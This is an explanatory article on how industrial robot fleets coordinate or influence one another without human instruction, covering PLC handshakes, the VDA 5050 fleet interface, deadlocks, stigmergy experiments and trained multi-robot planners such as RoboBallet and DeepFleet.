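# How industrial robots can coordinate or influence one another without human instruction, and the engineering that limits it

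## How a robot fleet is controlled, and what acting without instruction means

An industrial robot is a programmable machine that moves parts, tools or goods in a factory or warehouse. The term covers jointed arms, mobile robots that carry loads and, more recently, humanoids. Many work in groups. For example, one arm loads a machine, a second unloads it, and a vehicle takes the finished pallet away. A fleet is a group of robots that share a site, a network, a manager or a software model.

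Robots in a fleet routinely coordinate without a person ordering each move. Engineers write the rules beforehand, an operator starts production, and the robots then exchange signals for hours. A robot that reacts to another is therefore usually doing what its engineers built it to do. Robots influence one another through channels, meaning anything one robot can change and another can sense, such as a radio message or a parked pallet. Safety depends on which channels and effects the operator has allowed and what limits the operator has set on them.

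### One job, from the order to the motors

Factories arrange their control software in layers. The OPC Foundation's *ISA-95*, a summary of the standard of that name, lists five levels. Level 4 is business planning software, which holds the production order. Level 3 is manufacturing operations software, which turns the order into work for particular days, shifts and hours. Level 2 controllers react within a fraction of a second, Level 1 consists of sensors and actuators, and Level 0 is the physical process.

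A laboratory cell at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement institute, makes the lower levels concrete. Zimmerman (2019), in *Manufacturing Profile Implementation Methodology for a Robotic Workcell*, describes two arms that carry parts through four simulated machining stations. One arm alone could not reach all four. A job runs as follows:

1. A human operator starts the process from a control panel outside the work area.
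2. A proximity sensor detects a part at a station, and the station makes its own state available over the cell's network, including job progress and whether its doors are open.
3. A programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that runs fixed logic for a machine or line, reads all four stations and selects the next job for each arm.
4. Each arm has its own robot controller. While the arm is idle, this controller keeps querying the PLC until a job number appears.
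5. The robot controller runs the script that engineers stored under that number. Job 1, for instance, might be: move to Station 1, close the gripper, move to Station 2, open the gripper.
6. The arm's motors carry out the commands while the joints return their position, speed and electrical current. The controller then goes back to querying.

After the first step, nobody tells either arm to move, and neither arm's script needs to mention the other. When the first arm sets a part down at a station, a sensor detects it, and the PLC's logic can then assign a job to the second arm.

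People are deliberately left out of this loop. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes control loops with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes, and notes that people may be unable to meet such timing reliably. According to the guide, smaller systems with a PLC as the main controller run "with minimal human involvement".

A safety circuit, separate from these layers, uses sensors, logic and switches to bring the machinery to a safe state when a reading crosses a set threshold, whatever the production software has commanded. NIST explains that designers often keep such a system independent of all other controls so that a failure in the ordinary controls cannot disable it. The guide's main example comes from chemical, refinery and nuclear plants. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for US workplace inspectors, shows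 a safety scanner guarding the space around a robot arm.

The separation between safety and control systems is a matter of degree. Some newer safety systems exchange data with the control system, and in Zimmerman's cell the supervisory PLC also monitors the safety equipment. Combining two robots can also create safety gaps. In *Control Fusion for Safe Multi-robot Coordination*, Bostelman and Marvel (2014) tested an arm mounted on an automated vehicle. The standards of the time required each machine to fail safely on its own. Once the two were joined, their independent controllers had to share decisions about safe movement, but the standards overlapped little.

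### Arms, mobile robots and humanoids on the network

A mobile robot crosses the whole site, whereas an arm in a cell usually stays in one place near a PLC and serves only a few machines. The mobile robot depends on a wireless link to a fleet manager, the software that assigns tasks and routes. The German car industry association, VDA, and the engineering association VDMA publish the VDA 5050 interface for that link. Under VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), the fleet manager assigns orders, clears deadlocks, schedules battery charging and deals with doors and lifts. The robot locates itself, drives, carries out actions and continuously reports its state.

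The fleet manager holds the full map of permitted routes and releases them one stretch at a time. A robot that loses its connection keeps its order and drives on to the last point released to it. Over that distance it receives no instruction from a person or another machine, but the fleet manager has already fixed where the order ends. This limit applies only to the route. VDA places safety requirements, traffic logic and cybersecurity outside the document's scope, so engineers have to supply them by other means.

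The place of humanoids in the network is less settled. The Chinese manufacturer UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026 where its Cruzr robots pick parts from pallets and carry them between stations. *Trung Quốc xây nhà máy 10.000 robot mỗi năm*, a Vietnamese news report from Kiến Thức, says the company's manufacturing operations platform coordinates them with automated forklifts and driverless vehicles. This puts the humanoids under the same kind of Level 3 software as the rest of the plant. The report also says UBTECH has not fully disclosed how much human intervention its robots need, so the plant is much weaker evidence of autonomy than of network design.

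In a second arrangement, humanoids tend machines. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes 15 Kuavo humanoids at 15 workstations in a Chinese bearing factory, where engineers had to match them to the production line's cycle time. A Kuavo takes 35 to 40 seconds per loading cycle, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. The line sets the pace, and the robots have little reason to exchange information with one another. BMW is still testing humanoids in Spartanburg and Leipzig, and eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) stresses how much such tests depend on data, interfaces and IT architecture.

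The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. That figure includes robots for uses outside factories.

### When training replaces a script

The Kuavo robots could not hold the bearing parts steadily at first. They made about 15,000 training grasps while engineers adjusted grip force and software models. A robot trained this way no longer follows only written steps like those in the NIST cell.

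A *policy* is the function that turns a robot's observations into actions. It may be a short list of rules, but in newer robots it is often a *neural network*, a mathematical function with many internal numbers that a training program adjusts until the function produces the desired outputs. In *reinforcement learning*, the robot, usually a simulated one, tries actions, and the program scores the results with a number called the reward. The program then changes the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely. *Imitation learning* trains the policy to copy demonstrations instead of using a reward.

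In Ingenia's *Engineering swarm robotics*, Cambridge roboticist Amanda Prorok gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for finding the exit of a maze. She warns that real light and surfaces differ from simulated ones, so a robot can encounter conditions its policy was never trained on. She adds that larger models are harder to certify and their behaviour is harder to interpret.

Engineers can also train several policies together, a method called multi-agent reinforcement learning. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which the robots share a reward and a central scoring component during training, after which each may act separately. The robots can still coordinate in the ways they learned during training, even without the central component.

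### Communication, coordination and influence

These three words overlap in ordinary speech, and much confusion about robots comes from sliding between them.

*Communication* means passing a message, such as a radio packet or a voltage on a wire, over a link. It need not change anything. For example, a vehicle may broadcast its battery level to machines whose software ignores it.

Robots *coordinate* when information about one another makes their decisions interdependent. Sensing another robot or receiving its message is not enough. *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (Karam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a warehouse in which each robot picks a package at random. The robots serve a common goal but do not coordinate, and two may head for the same package. They coordinate once each robot broadcasts its choice and the others choose differently as a result.

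A robot can also get this information without receiving a message. *Perception-Aware Multi-UAV Implicit Coordination in the Wild* (2026) describes drones that use onboard perception to avoid obstacles and one another, with no communication between them. These drones fly outdoors rather than working in a factory, but the same principle applies to any robot with a camera or laser scanner, so robots can still influence one another after their radio link is cut.

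*Influence* is the broadest of the three terms and covers any change in one robot's behaviour that another robot causes. A broken-down vehicle that blocks an aisle influences every robot behind it without any message or joint plan.

Karam and colleagues define cooperation as requiring shared, non-adversarial intention, and their definition of coordination requires it too because it builds on cooperation. They concede that intention is difficult to apply to engineered systems, and they leave sabotage out of their survey. A safety analysis has to cover sabotage, and it does not need to include intention in its definitions, because analysts can establish from logs and code what one robot did and how another responded.

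### Three questions for any case

Did someone specify the signal? Did someone specify the response? Did the operator authorise both the channel and the goal?

Coordination is *scripted* if engineers wrote the signals and the response to each. It is *emergent* if the joint behaviour arises from rules or learned policies without anyone having specified it. Either kind is *unauthorised* if it uses a channel or serves a purpose that the operator has not allowed.

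Emergence does not require learning. In 1986 the programmer Craig Reynolds gave simulated birds three rules: steer away from a neighbour that is too close, match the heading of those nearby, and move towards the group. The birds flocked, although no line of the program described a flock. Reynolds told Ingenia that he had not been sure the rules would be enough, and that he needed a great many tests to tune about ten interacting parameters.

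Coordination without a central supervisor can still be scripted rather than emergent. *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* (2026) covers auction methods in which robots bid for tasks and converge on an assignment among themselves. No person chooses which robot takes which task, and the outcome varies from day to day, but the coordination is scripted because engineers wrote the rules for bidding and for turning bids into assignments.

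Four invented cases show how the answers come apart.

| Case | Who specified the signal? | Who specified the response? | Did the operator authorise the channel and the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An arm waits for a conveyor signal | Engineers | Engineers | Both |
| Two vehicles learn to pass on the same side | Nobody | Nobody | The goal; the channel only if the operator has reviewed it |
| A false report from one robot diverts another | Engineers | Engineers | The channel, but not the needless detour |
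| An infected robot infects the next | The attacker | The attacker | Neither |

The arm and the conveyor work without human instruction only in the sense that an engineer gave the instruction in advance, writing "when the sensor detects a part, pick it up" months before the part arrived. The two machines have no common goal, and the people who planned the line decided its purpose.

People chose a reward for the two vehicles but did not specify how they should pass each other. Suppose each vehicle earns 1 point for getting through an aisle and loses 10 for a collision. They score equally well whether both keep right or both keep left, so chance events early in training determine which side they use. The reward and the training history fully explain this habit, though an observer may mistake it for courtesy or an agreement. People readily make this kind of mistake. The neuroscientist Valentino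 Braitenberg described very simple machines that move towards or away from a light, and onlookers tend to call them aggressive or cowardly. The operator still has to attend to the vehicles' habit, because nobody wrote it down and it may fail when a vehicle with different software joins the fleet.

The false report is harder to classify, because every component may work as designed. A vehicle with a dirty scanner reports that a clear aisle is blocked, the fleet manager accepts the report, and a second vehicle takes a long detour. No person ordered that detour, although engineers did specify the general response to blocked aisles, and it was a sensible one. The first vehicle influenced the second through an authorised channel, and nobody was deceiving the system, as a human intruder would be if they had forged the report. Researchers in the University of Michigan's *Multi-Robot Systems & Swarms*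 programme design methods for groups that reach joint decisions, so that if one robot sends bad information, the others can still finish the mission safely.

In the last case, malicious code on one robot copies itself to a second over a maintenance connection. The operator gave no instruction, but whoever wrote the code did, by specifying what it sends and what it does on arrival. The two robots then behave alike, and may even act in step, so this is unauthorised scripted coordination. The intention remains the attacker's, however many robots the code reaches after the attacker has logged off.

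## Coordination by written rules and messages

An arm waiting at a conveyor needs only a signal that a part has arrived. Two arms that pick boxes from the same spot also have to avoid each other, so engineers use a handshake, a fixed exchange of signals that lets in one arm at a time.

### One token for two arms

Motoman's *Robot to Robot Interference and Avoidance Handshaking with PLC*, a support note from Yaskawa's robot brand, gives the steps for two arms on separate controllers. Each arm sends the PLC a "request" signal and a "clear" signal, and the PLC sends back an "OK to enter". The PLC's program also keeps a token, a marker in its memory that only one arm can hold. An entry goes like this:

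1. Arm 1 switches on its request.
2. The PLC checks whether either arm already holds the token. If neither does, it assigns the token to arm 1 and switches on "OK to enter".
3. Arm 1 checks for that signal and moves in. Its "clear" signal goes off as it crosses a boundary plane.
4. Arm 1 picks up the box and moves out, and "clear" comes back on.
5. Once arm 1 is clear and has dropped its request, the PLC takes the token back and can assign it to arm 2.

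The arms could instead monitor each other's positions and enter whenever the zone looks empty. A contributor to *Multimove collision prevention*, a thread on a forum run by the robot maker ABB, warns against this. Both arms may be heading for a collision while each still reads the other as clear. The PLC avoids the problem because a single program makes the decision and has only one token to give. If two requests arrive together, priority settles the matter, according to another ABB forum thread, *how to avoid collision between two robots?*

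Motoman warns that on one of its controllers, an arm starts to slow down only after the zone signal has changed, so engineers must make the zone large enough to cover the braking distance. They also have to add the request step to every job that enters the zone, including occasional ones such as quality checks. As a backup, the PLC compares the two "clear" signals and immediately cuts motor power if both arms are in the zone during automatic running.

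What happens when a signal fails depends on how engineers defined it. The ABB forum advice is to keep "clear" switched on only while the arm is outside. If the arm then loses power inside the zone, the signal goes off and the PLC correctly treats the zone as occupied. Working through the logic for other faults gives these outcomes:

| Fault | Outcome |
|---|---|
| "OK to enter" fails before arm 1 moves in | Arm 1 waits outside |
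| "OK to enter" fails while arm 1 is inside | Arm 1 is not clear, so it keeps the token and arm 2 stays out |
| "Clear" from arm 1 fails while it is outside | The PLC reads arm 1 as inside, and production stops |
| Arm 1's request fails just after it has checked its permission | The PLC may give the token to arm 2; if both arms enter, the backup check cuts the power |
| "Clear" from arm 1 sticks on, and arm 1 then loses power inside | The PLC frees the token and arm 2 can hit arm 1 |

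Only the stuck signal leads directly to a collision, because the permission and the backup check both rely on it.

### One transport order by radio

VDA 5050, the interface between mobile robots and their fleet manager, has to handle thousands of shared places in a warehouse and a wireless link that can drop messages. VDA (2026) released the current version, 3.0.0, on 20 April, though the document is dated March 2026.

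The official text describes a route as nodes, which are points on the floor, and edges, which connect them. In VDA's example, order 1234 takes a vehicle through nodes f, d, g, b and h. The fleet manager has released f, d and g, which form the *base*, the part the vehicle may drive. Nodes b and h form the *horizon*, which the fleet manager has planned but can still change. The vehicle must stop at g unless an update arrives first.

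The update repeats g, releases b and h, and adds a new node, i, to the horizon. Repeating g lets the vehicle check that nothing is missing. If this update is lost and the next one begins at h, the vehicle rejects the later update because its base still ends at g. It waits at g rather than driving a stretch it never received.

The fleet manager cannot take back a released stretch, because a withdrawal sent over an unreliable link might not arrive in time. VDA therefore requires it to treat the whole base as already driven. A cancel command exists, but VDA considers it unreliable for the same reason. A long base keeps the vehicle from braking when updates are late, but it also reserves more floor space.

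In the other direction, the vehicle reports its progress, load, errors and operating mode in a single state message. It sends one whenever something relevant changes, such as when it passes a node, and at least every 30 seconds. A program called a broker passes the messages on, and VDA specifies best-effort delivery, without confirmation, for most of them.

When a vehicle connects, it leaves a "last will" message with the broker. If the vehicle's regular signal stops unexpectedly, the broker publishes that message to notify the fleet manager that the connection has broken. The disconnected vehicle keeps driving to the end of its base, so the fleet manager has to keep that stretch free.

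Version 3.0 also supports robots that plan their own paths. They share their planned paths and estimated arrival times with the fleet manager, which can divide the floor into zones with different rules. A "release" zone works much like the space between the two arms. The robot requests access, and the fleet manager grants, queues or rejects the request. If no answer arrives in time, the robot stays out, even if its order already contains released nodes inside the zone. A grant can have an expiry time. The fleet manager can also revoke a grant, but it must treat the grant as still in force until the robot confirms the change.

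The zone rules work differently from the arms' "clear" signal when a person takes over a robot's controls. The robot then deletes its zone requests, even if it is standing inside a release zone. If the fleet manager treats the zone as empty because the request is missing, it could send in a second robot. VDA notes that the fleet manager can keep tracking the first robot's position and base its decision on that, but it does not prescribe this logic or any message authentication.

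### Robots that message each other directly

Robots can also exchange messages directly, without a PLC or fleet manager. Chef Robotics' *Introducing Robot-to-Robot Communication* (2026), a press release from a US company, describes such a system for robots that put food into trays along a shared conveyor. Each robot has a built-in radio, and the robots share a live feed of tray positions and orientations. When one robot fills a tray, it sends that information to the next robot downstream, which uses it to choose its own tray and when to release the food.

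The company claims higher throughput, less spillage and fewer missed trays, with speeds of up to 150 trays a minute, or one every 0.4 seconds, in some configurations. The release includes no comparison with the radios switched off and no test of lost messages.

Chef's robots use the information in the messages they receive to make their own decisions, unlike an arm that needs permission from a PLC, such as an "OK to enter" signal. As the company describes it, the coordination is still scripted. Chef says every robot also has its own perception system, so a robot whose radio fails can presumably still find the trays. It might not be able to tell which ones an upstream robot has already filled, because the system tracks trays but does not recognise ingredients. The likely result is a tray with a double portion or none, which is much less serious than two arms colliding.

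### Four vehicles that wait for ever

All these rules make a machine wait under certain conditions, but none guarantees that the wait will end. For example, four vehicles might fill a one-way ring of four places, each needing to move to the next place. If each vehicle follows the sensible rule of moving only when the next place is empty, none can move, and all four wait for ever.

No vehicle has broken a rule, and no engineer wrote an instruction to stop. The four could even free themselves by moving forward at the same moment, but the rule forbids a vehicle to start towards an occupied place. Computer scientists call this situation a deadlock. It needs four conditions to hold at once, often known as the Coffman conditions:

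- Mutual exclusion: a place has room for only one vehicle.
- Hold and wait: each vehicle keeps its own place while it waits for the next.
- No pre-emption: the system cannot take a place away from the vehicle standing in it.
- Circular wait: each vehicle waits for the one ahead, all the way round to the first.

A reservation rule removes hold and wait if it makes each vehicle reserve every place it needs before it enters. Suppose each vehicle enters the ring at one place and leaves from the next. Vehicle 1 then needs A and B, vehicle 2 needs B and C, vehicle 3 needs C and D, and vehicle 4 needs D and A. Vehicle 1 reserves A and B, and vehicle 3 reserves C and D. Vehicles 2 and 4 wait outside, holding no places, until the other two have left. However, the ring now holds only two vehicles at a time instead of four.

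Reserving only the next place would not help, because each vehicle would still occupy its own place while it requested another. Another remedy is to admit at most three vehicles. One place is then always empty, so the vehicle behind it can move and no circular wait can form.

Under VDA's rule for overlapping release zones, a robot that needs a space covered by two such zones must obtain both permissions before it enters. This does not fully prevent deadlock, because two robots could still wait outside, each holding a permission that the other needs. The fleet manager can break the deadlock by revoking one of the permissions, which amounts to pre-emption.

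Deadlocks can also build up slowly. Cao (2026), in *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution*, simulated 300 mobile robots of different types over three days and compared three ways of coordinating them. In one, robots reserved groups of neighbouring points together and gave way to each other locally. Throughput peaked at about 35 tasks a minute, began to collapse after about 30 hours, too late for a one-day trial to detect, and was close to zero by hour 42. This happened because the give-way rules could not clear the accumulated deadlocks. The robots finished fewer than 40% of their tasks.

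### How one delay spreads through a mixed fleet

A delay can spread through a fleet even without a deadlock. In an invented example, a forklift and a small carrier robot need the same crossing, and the plan sends the forklift first. The forklift takes 10 seconds to cross and the carrier takes 6. A person blocks the forklift for 120 seconds just before it reaches the crossing. If the order is fixed, the forklift leaves the crossing after 130 seconds and the carrier after 136, although the crossing was empty for two minutes. Any robot queuing behind the carrier also loses two minutes, and may then arrive late at another crossing where other robots have to wait for it.

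Cao's proposed coordinator, SCALE, can change the order. It keeps a graph of the robots' movements, in which a link from one movement to another means that the second may start only after the first has finished. If neither robot has started on the contested stretch, SCALE may reverse the link between their movements. An optimisation program chooses the link directions that minimise the sum of the robots' predicted finishing times. In the invented example, the fixed order gives a total of 130 + 136 = 266 seconds. Sending the carrier first reduces the total to 6 + 130 = 136 seconds, and the forklift still finishes at 130 seconds.

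A careless reversal could create a deadlock like the one in the ring, but the program's timing constraints prevent this. Every movement must start after the movements it depends on have finished. In a closed loop, some movement would have to start after its own end, which is impossible, so the program cannot choose such a loop.

Robots of different shapes complicate the plan further. The forklifts in Cao's tests are 2.1 metres long and need a turning radius of 1.6 metres, while the smallest robots are 0.76 metres square and turn on the spot. A turning forklift sweeps across points on the map that are not on its route. A rule of one robot per point would not account for this, so SCALE calculates the whole area a robot's body covers during a movement and marks every map point inside it as occupied.

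This shortcut also makes planning fast enough for live use. Cao took 10,000 local conflicts from the simulation and gave a planning program half a second for each. The program solved 90% of them when it used the marked points, but only 23% when it compared the robots' exact outlines.

To measure how well reordering limits delays, Cao simulated groups of 10 to 50 robots with random disturbances. Some status messages were lost, some robots started 5 seconds late, and each robot had a 2% chance per task of a two-minute stop, which represented human interference. With 50 robots, SCALE's reordering cut the average time by 18%, from 793 seconds with a fixed order to 648. The reduction was about 25% for groups of 20, from 396 seconds to 297, although the paper's text describes the 18% figure as the largest. A rival method that reorders robots greedily cut the time by less than 8% at every group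 size and made more than twice as many swaps as SCALE.

In the three-day simulation, SCALE mostly completed between 40 and 55 tasks a minute, and the better of the two methods compared with it averaged about 30% fewer. Cao also ran SCALE for three days in a real warehouse, where 100 robots completed about 30,000 tasks. The coordinator started a new planning round every 10 seconds, and path planning took between 0.7 and 1.8 seconds of each round. No other method was tested in that warehouse, so the evidence that SCALE outperforms other methods comes only from simulation.

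Cao proves that SCALE's plans are free of collisions and deadlocks, provided that the planner can find a workable set of paths and that each movement is really over when the system records it as complete. A missing status report only makes the next robot wait longer, but a false report of completion could send that robot into an occupied crossing.

Robots do collide in working warehouses. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) reports that a fire broke out at the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, London, on 16 July 2021, and that about 800 staff had left the building before firefighters arrived. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributes the fire to a collision of three robots on the grid they run on. Nobody was hurt, and the damage covered less than 1% of the grid. A day after that statement, Logistics Matters' *Fire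 at Ocado’s Erith CFC* (2021) reported that the fire brigade still considered the cause unclear. Ocado did not explain why the robots collided, so the incident does not show whether their coordination rules, messages or hardware failed.

### Coordination through things left on the floor

Robots can also coordinate through the changes they make to their surroundings. The French biologist P.P. Grassé named this kind of coordination *stigmergy* in 1959, after studying how termites build nests. Holland and Melhuish's *Stigmergy, Self-Organization, and Sorting in Collective Robotics* defines it as a process in which a local change in the environment triggers behaviour that changes the environment again. For example, a termite is more likely to drop its ball of mud where it senses other mud balls, so the first few random drops grow into columns.

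Beckers, Holland and Deneubourg (1994), in *From Local Actions to Global Tasks*, tried this with small mobile robots in a laboratory. They laid out 81 pucks on a regular grid in a square arena 2.5 metres across. Each robot had a C-shaped gripper for pushing pucks, but no radio, no map and no means of telling how large a pile was. It followed three rules:

1. Drive straight ahead.
2. At a wall or another robot, turn away through a random angle.
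3. When the gripper is pushing three or more pucks, back up to leave them behind, then turn through a random angle.

The robots eventually gathered all 81 pucks into a single pile, although none of these rules refers to one. A robot can knock pucks loose only if it grazes the edge of a cluster. If it hits the cluster more squarely, the pucks it is carrying trip the switch in the gripper, and it leaves them there. A robot carrying two pucks adds them wherever it strikes, so its chance of adding to a cluster grows with the cluster's radius, which grows with the square root of the number of pucks. A cluster of 36 is therefore twice as likely to receive them as a cluster of 9. Large clusters gain more pucks and lose fewer, so eventually only one cluster remains.

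The average time to finish fell as the group grew from one robot to three, then rose with four and five. To find out why, Beckers and colleagues counted encounters between robots over 20 minutes. A fourth robot added 20 robot-minutes of work but also roughly 100 extra encounters. Each encounter occupied two robots for about 4 seconds, so the extra encounters used up more than 13 of the 20 robot-minutes. Robots that met near a cluster also sometimes broke it up as they turned away from each other. The team ran each group size only three times, so the optimum of three robots is less certain than the general pattern.

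The experiment used purpose-built robots in an arena, so it does not show that factory robots organise themselves in this way. It does show that the channel requires only one robot that moves objects and another whose path depends on where those objects are. A warehouse vehicle that sets down a pallet in an aisle meets the first requirement, and any vehicle that steers around obstacles meets the second.

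People can still steer the outcome by changing the surroundings. Beckers and colleagues put a large saucer in the arena as a starting point, and three robots built the final pile around it in 126 minutes, slightly longer than they needed on average without it. The team then set out a plate and a saucer to see which one the pile would form around. When they stopped the run after 300 minutes, the plate lay on top of a cluster containing most of the pucks, and the robots had been gradually pushing the saucer towards it.

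## Coordination learned in training

The puck-pushing robots followed three written rules. In a trained system, a neural network takes the place of such rules.

How one robot can affect another depends on where engineers put the trained network. It can be a central planner that commands every robot, a model that forecasts how the fleet will move, or a policy that runs separately on each robot. A central planner produces a complete plan that engineers can check before the robots move. With separate policies, engineers can observe the joint behaviour only when the robots interact, in simulation or on the factory floor.

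### One network that moves eight arms

When several arms weld or assemble in one cell, someone has to decide which arm does each task, in what order and along what path. Each decision affects the others, because one arm's path can block another's. Engineers mostly make these decisions by hand, using interlocks like the token for two arms. Designing the movements often takes hundreds or thousands of hours, according to *RoboBallet* (Lai, Go and colleagues, 2025). The team, from Google DeepMind, University College London and the robotics software company Intrinsic, trained one network to make all three decisions together.

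RoboBallet uses a graph neural network, which represents every arm, task and obstacle in a scene as a node and joins the nodes with edges. Edges carry information, such as relative position, from each task and obstacle to each arm, and in both directions between arms. A scene with 8 arms, 40 tasks and 30 obstacles has 320 task edges, 240 obstacle edges and, by the paper's count, 64 edges between arms. The network applies the same function to every edge of one type, so it has to learn only once how an arm should avoid an obstacle, and it stays the same size when engineers add arms or tasks.

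The planner works in steps of a tenth of a second:

1. The program converts the current scene into a graph.
2. The network outputs a target speed for every joint. Eight arms with seven joints each need 56 speeds.
3. A simulator trims the speeds to the arms' limits. If a command would make an arm collide, the simulator holds that arm still for the step.
4. The simulator moves the arms, and the cycle repeats.

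During training, the network received a reward for each completed task and a penalty for each command that would have caused a collision. A task counted as complete when the arm's tool came within 2.5 centimetres and 15 degrees of its target. The arm then stood still for half a second to represent the work. Lai and colleagues trained the network for several days on random layouts, without specifying which arm should take a task or give way. The division of labour therefore emerged from training, but the arms exchange no messages and one program commands them all.

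In simulation, doubling the number of arms from four to eight cut the average time for 20 tasks from about 7.5 seconds to 4.5. The paper reports this as a 60% reduction, and Intrinsic repeats the figure in a blog post, but the reduction is actually 40%. That is still close to the best possible result, because four arms sharing the work equally do five tasks each, while the busiest of eight arms must do at least three, which is 40% fewer.

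The team also used the planner to find better positions for the arms. An optimisation program tried different layouts, and the best ones cut the time by up to 33% compared with a default layout that had an arm at each corner of the table. This gain comes from moving the arms, so it does not measure how much better RoboBallet plans than a human programmer.

Intrinsic claims that the plans often beat traditional methods and expert designs by about 25% in laboratory tests, but its post does not describe those tests. Lai and colleagues compared RoboBallet with a conventional search on smaller problems, where only one arm could reach each task. The two produced plans of similar length. Each had an advantage, since the search ignored collisions between arms and RoboBallet had a looser target.

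The eight-arm results all come from simulation. On real hardware, the team ran four arms in a laboratory cell, after smoothing the planned movements and training the network to keep a margin of 1 centimetre. The arms only moved to target positions, without gripping or welding anything, and no task had to be finished before another could start. RoboBallet has not been tested on a production line.

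The main safety advantage is that engineers can run the whole plan in a simulator and inspect it before the arms move. If they approve it, the arms carry out fixed movements, much as they would with a handwritten script. The movements would no longer be fixed in advance if the planner ran live, for example to redistribute tasks after an arm failed. The planner is fast enough to do this, taking about 0.3 milliseconds per step on a data-centre graphics chip, but Lai and colleagues leave perception and accurate tracking to future work.

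### Forecasting traffic on a warehouse floor

*DEEPFLEET* (2025) describes the DeepFleet models, which Amazon Robotics trained on records from hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots. The models predict what each robot will do next from the robots' recent positions, headings, destinations and loads, but they do not command the robots. A central coordinator had issued the tasks in those records, so the models learned the traffic that resulted from its decisions.

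Amazon compared four model designs that differ mainly in how much of the floor they use as input. It tested them on seven days of data from seven floors that it had left out of training. Each model forecast 60 seconds ahead by repeatedly using its last prediction as the starting point for the next.

| Model | Input | Parameters | Training data, in robot-hours | Position error | Congestion delay error |
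|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | Each robot's surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots | 97 million | About 5 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | Each robot's recent history and a snapshot of the whole floor | 840 million | About 700,000 | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | The whole floor as an image, with one pixel per location | 900 million | About 3 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |
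| Graph-floor | The whole floor as a graph of locations and permitted moves | 13 million | About 2 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

Position error is the average distance between the predicted and actual paths, after a calculation has aligned their timing as well as possible. The congestion measure starts from the share of travel time that robots lose because other robots are in the way:

delay share = (actual travel time − unobstructed travel time) ÷ actual travel time

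The unobstructed time is how long the same trips would take if robots could pass through one another. If a group of trips takes 100 seconds and would have taken 80 unobstructed, the delay share is (100 − 80) ÷ 100, or 20%.

The congestion delay error in the table is the relative error in that share. If the true share were 20%, the robot-centric model's error of 3.4% would mean a forecast of about 19.3% or 20.7%. The image-floor model's error of 186.6% would mean a forecast of about 57%, so it badly overestimated congestion.

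The robot-centric model's position forecasts were off by nearly 9 metres, but it predicted the amount of congestion almost correctly. These forecasts might help a fleet manager avoid a busy area, but they are far too coarse to prevent a collision. The results also suggest that a robot's immediate surroundings matter more than a view of the whole floor. However, the comparison is uneven because Amazon sized the models to fit the available hardware and trained the robot-centric model on about seven times as much data as the robot-floor model.

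A forecast affects robots only when other software uses it to assign tasks or choose routes. A queue in one aisle can then change the route of a robot on the far side of the building, even though that robot and those in the queue never sense each other.

Amazon says it has already taken this step. The Robot Report's *Amazon launches new AI foundation model, deploys 1 millionth robot* (2025) reported the company's claim that DeepFleet would improve its fleet's travel time by 10%, but gave no baseline and described no trial. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* later described the benefit as current and gave it as a 10% increase in the efficiency of robot deployments.

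The published forecasting tests cannot confirm either claim because they did not use the models to route robots. If congestion took up 20% of travel time, the claimed 10% cut in travel time would require removing half of all congestion, unless better task assignment also shortened the trips.

### Training together, acting separately

In multi-agent reinforcement learning with a shared reward, training looks for the set of policies that maximises

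J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the team's rewards at successive steps, and each depends on what all the robots do. E means the average over many runs. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. Each robot still chooses its action from its own observations alone.

When robots share a reward in training, one robot can earn more by helping another. If it waits at a doorway and a second robot delivers a part sooner as a result, both receive a higher reward, so robots can learn to wait without being given a rule about doorways. But when each robot learns independently, it is hard to determine whether a higher reward came from its own action or a teammate's.

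Many teams address this problem during training with a central *critic*, a second network that uses every robot's observations to estimate how well the robots are doing as a team. The training program uses these estimates to adjust the policies.

*Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge, 2026) applies this arrangement to machine tending, in which mobile robots collect finished parts from machines and take them to a drop-off area. Its method, FMAPPO, combines laser-scanner readings with information about the task. The reward is partly individual. A robot earns 15 points for collecting a part and 30 for delivering it, and loses 25 for starting a collision. A small penalty for parts left waiting at the machines applies only to robots that are carrying nothing.

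Although each policy runs on its own robot, the robots communicate. Each sends the other its position, heading, speed and whether it is carrying a part, and the machines signal when a part is ready. Engineers specified these messages, and the policies learned during training how to respond to them. The experiments varied sensor noise and how often the robots made decisions, but did not test what happens when the link fails.

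In simulation, two robots served two machines in an arena measuring 6 metres by 6 metres. Each episode lasted 15 seconds, long enough for the machines to produce four parts. Averaged over seven training runs, robots trained with FMAPPO collected 3.71 parts and delivered 3.34. Robots trained with the standard method on which FMAPPO builds collected 2.50 and delivered 1.62, while those trained with a stronger alternative collected 3.33 and delivered 2.77.

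The FMAPPO robots also had 1.69 collisions per episode, compared with 2.06 and 1.99 for the other methods. The count overstates physical contact because it includes any overlap between the safety circles drawn around robots and other objects, and it counts an overlap between two robots twice. Even so, with more than one such event every 15 seconds, the policy cannot be the only protection against collisions.

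In the physical tests, Abdalwhab and colleagues ran the same trained policy on two real robots with their arms disabled. Boxes stood in for the machines, and a laptop simulated the parts. In seven one-minute runs across two layouts, the only contact was a light touch against a box. The robots completed the task even in a layout where they started at equal distances from both machines, so that distance alone could not determine which robot should go where.

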